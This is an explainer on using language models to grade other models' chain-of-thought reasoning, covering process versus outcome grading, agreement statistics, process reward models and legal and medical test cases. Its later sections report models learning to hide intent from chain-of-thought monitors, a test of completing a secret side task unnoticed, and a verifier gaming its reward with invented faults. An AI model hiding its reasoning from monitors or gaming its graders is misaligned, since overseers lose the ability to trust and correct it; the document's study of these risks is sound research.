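# Language models as judges of chain-of-thought reasoning, and how far their grades can be trusted in expert domains

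## How one language model grades another's reasoning

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text in reply to a prompt. It usually answers hard questions better if it first works through the problem in writing. This written reasoning is called its chain of thought, and the user often never sees it. Developers and researchers want to know whether the reasoning is sound, but people cannot read all of it, so they increasingly use a second language model to grade it. The second model is the judge, and the first is the graded model. The text being graded is a reasoning trace, which can be either a private chain of thought or a solution written for a reader.

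Suppose a doctor asks a model about a patient with type 2 diabetes who takes metformin, and whose kidney filtration rate has fallen to 25 millilitres a minute, where a healthy young adult has 90 or more. The model writes:

1. A rate of 25 means severely reduced kidney function.
2. Metformin is toxic to kidney tissue and has caused the decline.
3. The patient should stop taking metformin.

The answer is right, since prescribing guidance rules the drug out below a rate of 30. Step 2 is false because metformin does not damage the kidneys. The kidneys clear it from the blood, so when they fail, it builds up and raises the risk of a dangerous excess of acid. Outcome grading passes this trace because it scores only the final answer, while process grading scores each step and fails the trace at step 2. The difference matters because a model that holds this false belief may take another patient,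 with mildly reduced kidney function, off a drug that suits them.

The terms "outcome supervision" and "process supervision" come from work on training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines the first as feedback on the final result and the second as feedback on each step of the chain of thought.

Model-written solutions that reach the right answer contain a wrong step often enough to be a concern. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked such solutions step by step. Among solutions with the right answer, they found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school word problems, 18.8% for a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets. The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of the time, so the percentages are dated, but this error rate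 rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which earlier steps each conclusion rests on in longer chains of thought. It finds that 79.6% of errors never connect to the final answer, often because the model abandoned the approach that contained them. Another 6.0% feed into a final answer that is correct anyway, as the metformin error does. A judge that fails a trace for any false sentence would therefore reject many traces whose final argument is sound.

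### What the judge receives and what it returns

The judge's only information about a case comes from its training and its prompt. The prompt includes at least the question and something to grade, which may be the answer, the trace or both. The order in which the judge receives information can also matter. In the medical audit in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), the judge receives two full traces with their answers and scores the quality of the reasoning before it is given the correct answer. The audit's instructions count a correct answer supported by faulty reasoning as a risk of harm, alongside wrong answers and dangerous omissions.

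Most prompts also contain criteria. The best-known early criteria, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), are loose. The judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a brief explanation followed by a verdict. A rubric is a more specific written list of criteria, often with points. For the metformin question, a rubric might give two points for stopping the drug, two for naming build-up in the blood as the reason and one for proposing another treatment. The trace above would earn two out of five.

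Writing a rubric is slow work for experts. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes a system for law that avoids this by extracting the criteria automatically from court judgments. More elaborate rubrics do not necessarily give better grades. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of setting up a judge on essays, biology answers and attempts to elicit harmful output. Compared with their baseline judges, using a single rubric in a single prompt cut the average distance from expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale. Splitting the rubric into separately graded criteria did worse.

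The judge may also get a reference answer, a solution known or believed to be right. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that a reference reduced errors when OpenAI's GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, which made twenty judgments. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. That fell to 6 when the prompt had it solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and put that solution in the prompt as a reference.

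In one of their cases, the question asks for the total cost of some books, which is $280, and one of the two candidate answers is $295. When asked to solve the problem itself, GPT-4 got $280. As a judge, it worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. The test is tiny and the model is old, but it showed that a model that can solve a problem can still fail to grade it correctly.

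The judge model returns a verdict of pass or fail, a score for a single response on a scale such as 1 to 10, or a preference between two responses, with ties allowed.

Comparing pairs helps when the differences are small, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten candidates make 45 pairs. Pairwise comparison also exposes the judge to position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 stuck to its choice 65% of the time and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%. Their remedy, still common, is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

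For process grading, the most informative output is the location of an error. In *ProcessBench*, the judge returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. A process reward model, which is trained to score each reasoning step, can produce the same output with a cut-off. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) selects the first step that scores below 0.5. Both stop at the first error because later steps become hard to classify. For example, step 3 of the metformin trace is a correct recommendation but follows from a false statement, so two careful graders could mark it differently.

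Some systems require judges to do more than locate a flaw. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) has several judges list the flaws they find, with step numbers and quotations, and then merges the lists. The merging instructions require rewriting any criticism that could apply unchanged to a completely different problem.

### Four uses of a grade

The same grade can serve four purposes, and an error in it costs something different in each.

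The most familiar use of a language-model judge is to measure another model. The graded model answers a few hundred or a few thousand benchmark questions, and its average grade becomes its result. Expert graders remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive, and specialised fields have few of them. The use of judges has grown quickly in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used one, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Of the 24 that dealt with medical knowledge and question answering, 9 graded the quality of the clinical reasoning and 11 the correctness of answers. Random grading errors largely cancel out over many questions, but a consistent bias towards one model's style remains in the average and can change how models rank.

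Grades can also be used to choose among a model's answers. The model produces many attempts at one question, the judge ranks them, and the user sees only the top-ranked one. *JURIST* (2026) trains a small judge to do this for computer code, where running the programs against tests shows whether the judge chose well. Selection requires more accuracy from a judge than measurement does, because it keeps only the attempt with the highest score. Among a hundred attempts, the one the judge overrates most has a good chance of being selected.

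In training, the grade becomes a reward. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) uses a judge that compares two medical traces on five criteria, including whether the reasoning works backwards from a target answer, and uses its preference as a training signal. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates rewards from pairwise comparisons. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of five, a response that beats three of the other four gets 0.75. Training this way took about six times as long as training with a judge that scores each response alone.

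The algorithm in that study, group relative policy optimisation, then takes each reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

A positive value makes the model more likely to write that response again, and a negative value makes it less likely. The value depends only on how the response's score compares with the others in its group, so training reinforces a poor trace if the judge scores the others even lower. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes judges and rubrics as the main way to extend such training to tasks that no program can check, and adds that the scores are proxies for the real objective. Over thousands of updates, the model learns to do whatever raises the score.

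The last use is monitoring models as they work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) uses judges to check coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own, for boundary violations such as tampering with the settings of the system they run on. Violations are very rare, so a judge can miss every one and still grade almost all cases correctly.

### Measuring agreement between a judge and an expert

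To test a judge, researchers usually have experts grade a sample of the same traces, then compare the experts' grades with the judge's. Percent agreement, the share of traces on which the two give the same grade, is easy to understand but can easily be inflated.

Take 100 traces. Judge and expert both pass 85 and both fail 5. On the other 10 they split: the judge passes 5 that the expert fails, and fails 5 that the expert passes. Agreement is 90%. But each of them passes 90 traces out of 100, and two graders who handed out passes at that rate at random would agree quite often anyway. They would both pass a trace with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two actually fill:

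$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The 0.44 fits what happened to the traces that matter. The expert failed ten, and the judge caught five of them.

Macro F1 addresses the same weakness in another way. The F1 score for a grade is twice the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the sum of the number of times each gave it. For "pass" that is 170/180, or 0.94, and for "fail" it is 10/20, or 0.50. Macro F1 is the plain average, 0.72, so the rare grade counts as much as the common one. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses macro F1 to compare its automatic grader with physicians, and also computes it between two physicians to gauge how hard the grading is for people. *ProcessBench*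 also reports an "F1", but defines it as the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of the four. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

with $D_o$ the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It takes any number of graders, tolerates missing grades and lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement costs. On a five-point scale with squared differences, a 4 against a 5 costs 1 and a 1 against a 5 costs 16. *Rating Roulette* (2025) applies it to repeated runs of a single judge, to see whether the judge agrees with itself.

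The table gives all four measures for the example and for two variations with the same 90% agreement. In the first variation, the judge passes every trace without reading it. In the second, the expert fails half the traces, and the judge disagrees with the expert on ten, passing five that the expert fails and failing five that the expert passes.

| 100 traces | Agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 | Alpha | Faulty traces caught |
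|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 5 of 10 |
| Judge passes everything | 90% | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0 of 10 |
| Half the traces faulty | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 45 of 50 |

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one grade is very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the judge Gemini-3-Flash reaches a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds that hardly ever occur. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes such low scores to this effect, known as the prevalence paradox. For example, if an expert and a judge each flag one run out of 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98% of the runs. Agreement expected by chance is 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01.

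The quirk is real, but the judge still missed the only violation in this case. A handful of violations cannot show much either way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha for this reason. Evaluations should also report how many violations the judge caught.

Published figures also depend on which cases are counted. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, and found agreement of around 85% but a kappa near 0.48. Most of the gap comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out every case that the human called a tie, while kappa includes them. The paper instead attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, since a vote can go to either answer or to a tie, but correcting 85% for that much chance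 agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who built MT-Bench, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. With chance agreement at 33%, the 66% figure gives a kappa of 0.49.

A judge can grade consistently and still make systematic errors. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability but had the strongest position bias of the 21 models tested. Researchers often report correlation for numerical scores, but this can also miss systematic errors. If a judge gives every trace two points too many, its scores still correlate perfectly with the expert's.

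### Where the practice came from

Model grading of reasoning began with school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On new problems, the verifier ranked 100 solutions and the system returned the top one, which helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. However, the verifier's training data counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number by bad reasoning. Results also got worse past about 400 candidates, which the team attributed to solutions that the verifier wrongly ranked highly. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) addressed the problem of bad reasoning in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based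 feedback*, the first full comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. They found that training on final answers alone gave about as many right answers but more faulty reasoning behind them. One solution correctly concluded that 12 face masks were used in two days, but got there by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". They doubted that the results would carry over to fields where a bad process can help produce a well-rated outcome, and warned that the written steps need not match the computation inside the model.

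The 2023 study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues popularised the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" and extended the practice well beyond mathematics. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from six chatbots to the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, and the team added a sample of votes by visitors to a public website. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the first group 85% of the time, slightly more than the 81% agreement among the people themselves. The headline result, over 80% agreement and on a par with people, has since been used to justify many other judges. It measured agreement about which answer people preferred, though, and the team also reported that GPT-4 was poor at grading mathematics. They could not determine whether judges favour their own output. Norman and colleagues found that two judges can agree with people's preferences to a similar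 degree but differ widely in how well they judge correctness. GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had kappas of 0.45 and 0.49 on MT-Bench, but 0.31 and 0.88 on JudgeBench, a set with objectively right and wrong answers.

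## The case for grading each step of the reasoning

Outcome grading gives full marks to traces that reach the right answer by luck or by two mistakes that cancel out. When the grade is also the training reward, training reinforces the mistakes along with the answer. A model rewarded for the metformin trace would learn the trace's false claim about kidney damage as well as its sound advice.

People who favour process grading also argue that it gives more information. A fail on a forty-line solution shows only that it contains an error, while a fail on line 12 shows what to fix. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the OpenAI study that did most to popularise this view, points out that most model-written solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more overall fail adds little. Some work, such as a mathematical proof, has no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo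 and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for grading the reasoning itself.

Another argument for grading each step is safety. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that step feedback directly rewards a model for reasoning that is "endorsed by humans", whereas feedback on results may reward a process that nobody would approve of. Critics dispute two assumptions behind this argument, that the written steps produced the answer and that training will not teach the model to hide reasoning that the grader would mark down.

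### What the 2023 experiment tested

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people labelled the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. OpenAI released the roughly 800,000 labels as a dataset called PRM800K. To make good use of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that its current process reward model rated highly. The model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a later simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. The team used labels only up to the first wrong step.

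It then compared a process grader, trained on the step labels, with an outcome grader, trained on final answers. For each test problem, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and each grader picked the one it scored highest. The process grader's pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome grader's pick and 69.6% for the most common answer, chosen without a grader. The process grader's lead grew with the number of solutions. It also led on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, where each grader chose among 100 solutions. On those questions, the process grader scored 72.9%, the outcome grader 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

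The two graders were trained on different solutions, so the team ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of feedback varied. The large process reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. Graders trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Some of this gain came from catching solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The large model could fail those solutions, so even its single overall mark was a better training label than a check of the final answer.

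Uesato and colleagues had found no such gain in correct answers on grade-school problems. The 2023 team attributed the difference to scale, because in its own results, too, a small amount of step feedback did no better than a large amount of outcome feedback.

OpenAI called the result a negative "alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics. But the experiment measured success by final answers and used the graders to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. It therefore did not test whether step feedback produces reasoning that people endorse.

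Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared both kinds of reward on a very small scale, training a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. They rewarded one version for the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, and another for its final answer alone. The version rewarded for its steps answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for the version rewarded for its final answer.

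The reasoning got worse, however. On the 45 questions for which the team examined traces, 22% of the step-rewarded model's traces were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model and 56% for the model before training. This is clear from the results table, although it contradicts the abstract. The step-rewarded model's traces were long and often repetitive. A mixed reward, weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the answer, did much better, with 61.1% right answers and 60% valid traces. The sample is small, and matching a reference is a crude test of a step, since a sound solution that takes another route scores low. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rewarding steps improves reasoning.

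### How a process reward model scores a solution

Take a simple problem. A coat costs $80, the shop takes 25% off, and the buyer pays 10% tax on the reduced price. A model writes:

1. 25% of $80 is $20.
2. The reduced price is $60.
3. The tax is 10% of $80, which is $8.
4. The total is $60 + $8 = $68.

Step 3 takes the tax on the wrong amount. It should be $6, which makes the total $66.

To build a process reward model, developers need many solutions split into steps, with each step labeled right or wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines and discarded everything after the first wrong step.

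The grading model is an existing language model with the part that predicts the next word replaced by a small component that returns a number at the end of each step. The whole model is then trained to return a number close to 1 after sound steps and close to 0 after faulty ones. Once trained, it reads a new solution once and scores every step.

Suppose the scores for the coat are 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.98. Choosing between whole solutions requires a single number, and there are several ways to get one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies the scores, to estimate the probability that every step is right:

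$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.40 \times 0.98 \approx 0.37$$

Another option is the minimum, here 0.40, which treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. The product and the minimum often agree, but the product penalises length. A solution with twenty steps that each score 0.95 has a product of 0.36, slightly lower than the faulty coat solution's, although its minimum is 0.95. A third option is to use only the last score. For the coat solution this is 0.98, because the sum in step 4 is correct, so the error would go unnoticed. Even so, the last score is the best choice for some process reward models, depending on where their training labels came from.

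### Where the step labels come from

Human annotators are the obvious source of step labels, but they are expensive, and most later work has looked for a substitute. The most common one uses final answers. A model writes several continuations of the solution from the end of each step, and a program counts how many reach the known right answer. The step's label can be the share of continuations that succeed, or "right" if at least one does. Zhang and colleagues, who used eight continuations per step, found that the second rule worked better.

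These labels measure the chance of success from a given point, not whether the step is sound. A capable model may notice the wrong tax in step 3 and correct it, so the step gets a good label. On a hard problem, all eight continuations may fail after a sound step. The labels can be badly wrong in medicine, as the metformin trace shows. After the false statement that the drug is toxic to kidney tissue, nearly every continuation would still tell the patient to stop taking it, so the false step would get a nearly perfect label.

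This also explains the last-score rule. If each score predicts success from that point on, the last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on continuations, while the product or the minimum worked best for models trained on labels from people or a judge.

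The third source of training labels is a prompted judge, a general language model that reads the solution and marks each step.

The newest method needs neither people nor known answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a language model gives to that sign. For each position $j$ where the first error could be, they add up the logarithms of these probabilities:

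$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ is the probability of a plus after step $t$ and $p_j^-$ the probability of a minus after step $j$. If the plus signs after the four coat steps had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.98, a first error at step 3 would get 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.56. No error at all would get 0.37, and the other three positions would share the remaining 0.07. The model's own probabilities therefore point to step 3.

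Gadetsky and colleagues improved on this by placing many marked solutions in one prompt, so that each serves as an example for the next. They then trained a process reward model to find the error positions that score highest together. The joint score could rise simply because every solution had its error marked at the same position, so they had to correct for this. On *ProcessBench*, the trained model's F1 averaged about 48 across the four problem sets, against 37 for the same language model scoring each solution separately.

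The paper acknowledges that its grader may be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors. As a training reward, the grader held up better than a supervised model built from the same data, though one of the three models trained with it still learned to exploit its grades.

### Which labels locate errors best

Zhang and colleagues compared the first three sources directly, using models with seven billion parameters. They tested each process reward model on *ProcessBench* and on choosing one solution out of eight, a task scored only on the final answer.

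| Source of step labels | Training examples | Locating the first error (F1) | Choosing one of eight (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Prompted judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Continuations, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Continuations, an older public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

The model trained on human labels located errors best, with less than a third as much training data as the model trained on the judge's labels. The annotators had labeled only one set of competition problems, but the advantage carried over to harder olympiad problems. On the team's own data, the ranking reversed when the models had to choose among eight answers. The differences were small, though, and none of the four models did better than taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.

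A plausible explanation for the reversal is that, when only answers count, a grader gets no credit for correctly rejecting a solution that has a right answer but a faulty step, and may even lose some. On *ProcessBench* solutions of this kind, the model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of cases, averaged over the four problem sets, while the one trained on the older continuation data found it in 3.8%. Zhang and colleagues also found that four published process reward models each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. These models were meant to grade steps but had shifted towards grading answers. A survey by Yang and colleagues concludes that recognising right answers and finding wrong steps are different abilities, and that tests should report both.

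Zhang and colleagues combined two imperfect sources, the judge and the continuations, by keeping only the solutions where both agreed on the location of the error. They matched the judge's performance with this smaller set, about 40% of the total. A larger version of the method raised the F1 of a seven-billion-parameter model to 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored 87.9.

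*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from a proof-checking program with the human labels in PRM800K by training the same small model on each. The program's labels gave better results on four of five benchmarks. The exception was *ProcessBench*, where the human labels led by 83.0 to 74.9. Like PRM800K, *ProcessBench* consists of solutions to problems with a final answer, while most of the other four benchmarks involve proofs. Which labels are best seems to depend on the kind of reasoning as well as on the labeller.

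### Graders that explain what is wrong

A process reward model returns scores without reasons. Many current systems instead prompt a general model to examine the steps and report what is wrong. This used to work poorly. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that changing a few words of the instructions could change the F1 score by three or four points, and that many outputs contained no usable verdict. Sometimes the judge ignored the solution and tried to solve the problem itself.

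Newer models are much better at checking reasoning steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prompted four commercial models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and got scores between 79.8 and 84.9 on *ProcessBench*. A prompted verifier also needs no training data. Developers can have one model write a set of solutions, check the steps of each, copy the ones that score well and revise the copies using the criticism.

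General instructions such as "find the first error" give a judge little idea of what errors look like in a particular field. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, therefore build lists of real errors. They take traces that ended in wrong answers, remove the explorations that did not affect the result, and have a language model compare the rest with the correct solution and describe what went wrong. Each description gets a keyword and instructions for recognising the error. The lists for software, mathematics and chemical engineering have about 250 items each. To grade a new trace, the judge picks the relevant keywords, checks only the items under them, and fails the trace if any item matches.

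The lists improved the judge's accuracy by up to 11.6%. Used as a training reward, they brought a small model close to the performance of one trained on verified answers, with less than a fifth as many known answers. But this method only partly does what the original argument for process grading called for, because its lists come from traces with wrong answers and are meant to catch errors that lead to wrong answers. The metformin error didn't make the answer wrong, so it would never get onto such a list from that trace.

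Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that lists the faults it finds in a mathematical proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first they trained it only to match human experts' scores. They noticed that if the experts gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could earn the full reward by also answering 0.5, even if the faults it listed did not exist.

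To discourage the verifier from inventing faults, a second model checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real and justify its score. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses to train this second model. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the second model's rating, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second model produced these ratings, so they are not independent evidence that the faults were real.

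The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. Its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof therefore earns 0.24 if the model accurately lists its faults, and nothing if the model claims it is perfect.

The last two rounds of training used no human labels. The system produced many analyses of each proof, used the second model to check every reported fault, and accepted a low score only if enough of the analyses behind it were confirmed. This method assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. Human experts graded the finished system's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. A model that grades reasoning can therefore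 support training where there is no final answer to check, at least in a field where experts broadly agree on what makes a proof valid.

### Law as a test outside mathematics

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* uses the structure of legal reasoning to build a dataset called LEGIT from 24,406 judgments of Korean district courts. A language model turns each judgment into a tree of issues. The top issue is the claim, for example that an insurer must pay out after a death. That claim depends on the issues below it, such as whether the death was an accident under the policy, which depend in turn on narrower ones, such as whether the cause was external, like choking, or an existing illness. Each issue comes with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. The researchers checked and corrected by hand the 300 cases used for testing.

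The graded model receives the facts and the claim and must predict the court's order, with reasons. A judge model then scores this trace out of 10 against the tree of issues. The right order earns 5 points. Discussing the issues below the top of the tree earns up to 2 points, and deciding them as the court did earns up to 3, with both amounts divided equally among the issues. In a case with four such issues, a trace that gets the order right, discusses three issues and decides two of them correctly scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8. A lucky guess at the order with no relevant reasoning scores 5.

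Two groups of licensed lawyers used these rubrics to grade answers to 44 of the problems, and their scores agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87). Agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini models ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. Small open models agreed less with the lawyers, and the smallest Gemma model tested reached only 0.20, even though the rubric gave it the court's conclusions. These figures compare total scores, in which disagreements about single issues can partly cancel out.

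Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge whose errors the team examined most closely, tended to be too lenient. It often gave credit when a trace mentioned a legal concept similar to the right one but not the same, a difference lawyers treat as decisive. Still, different judge models agreed with each other more when they graded separate issues than when the researchers gave them the whole court judgment and asked for one score from 0 to 10.

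Training on these scores made models decide more issues correctly but cover fewer of them. The scoring gives more points for a correct conclusion than for raising an issue, but a lawyer preparing a case may care more about missed issues.

### When steps are not simply right or wrong

Mathematics suits process grading unusually well, because a line of a proof either follows from the earlier ones or it does not. Most expert reasoning lacks such a clear test. A doctor who writes that pneumonia is more likely than a blood clot is weighing evidence, and another careful doctor might weigh it differently. Similarly, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when models act as agents, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Developers therefore estimate this from the outcome, which has the same weakness as continuation labels. The paper adds that a learned step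 judge can be gamed, just as a learned judge of answers can. OpenAI said in 2023 that nobody knew how well its results would apply beyond mathematics.

LEGIT's reply is to grade issues instead of sentences. But this works because a court has already decided each issue. The researchers kept only cases where the law determines the outcome and left out those that depend on a judge's discretion, such as those about the length of a prison sentence. They also chose law because medicine and finance rely more on probability and data. The lawyers therefore agreed closely on the kind of expert reasoning where one would most expect agreement.

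Another reply is to stop labelling each step right or wrong. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's whole record of work against several criteria, on a scale of 20 levels. It averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of taking the single most likely score. If a judge gives 60% probability to a 14 and 40% to a 15, the result is 14.4. This separates attempts that an ordinary judge would score the same, and such ties occurred in 27% of comparisons on a set of command-line tasks. Using three criteria together picked the better attempt 78.3% of the time, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion.

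The method also set a record on MedAgentBench, but this medical benchmark tests whether agents complete tasks in a simulated health-record system, not whether they argue a diagnosis well. A single score for the whole transcript also doesn't show where the error is, and locating errors was a large part of the case for grading steps.

The case for grading each step is stronger if the judge grades only statements of fact. Expert traces mix these with judgements, and a judge can mark the facts right or wrong even where the judgements have no agreed answer. The false claim about metformin is an error of this kind, as is a misquoted statute or a misread laboratory result. Catching only these errors would still prevent some harm, but it would leave the weighing of evidence ungraded, which is what people consult an expert for.

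## The case for keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

Some researchers object to process grading even where the judge marks every step correctly. They value a chain of thought as evidence about the model that wrote it, and they think this evidence is reliable only while the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look good. On this view, judges may read a chain to measure a model or catch misbehaviour, but their scores should not feed into training. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), an essay by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour.

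Penalising claims in the chain of thought can hide a model's factual errors, even when nobody suspects bad intentions. In the metformin trace, the claim about kidney damage shows a developer that the model has a fact wrong. If training penalises that claim, the model may correct the mistake, or it may stop writing the claim down but keep making the same recommendations. Both changes earn the same grade, and the chain no longer shows which one happened.

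OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that a model trained against a judge of its reasoning can learn to hide its intent and still misbehave. The company recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on chains of thought. It suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean up chains that are unfit to show to users.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, explains why an unrewarded chain is informative. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes something. For a long enough line of reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so part of the reasoning must pass through the chain. Models also tend to write out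 their reasoning when they don't need to. Training can weaken this habit more easily than it can remove the need to write out long reasoning. When only final answers are rewarded, a model loses no reward for writing something in its chain that would lose it marks in its answer.

### Two companies graded chains by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep chains of thought out of the reward. In 2026, both disclosed that they had failed to.

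Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward came from a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the document doesn't give separate percentages for them.

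Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping things out of its chain of thought. In one test, models had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. The test can't separate the effect of the error from the effect of greater general ability.

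Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their developers, lists two earlier incidents of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One error exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the chain of thought of the older Opus 4, apparently because staff had no clear policy against it.

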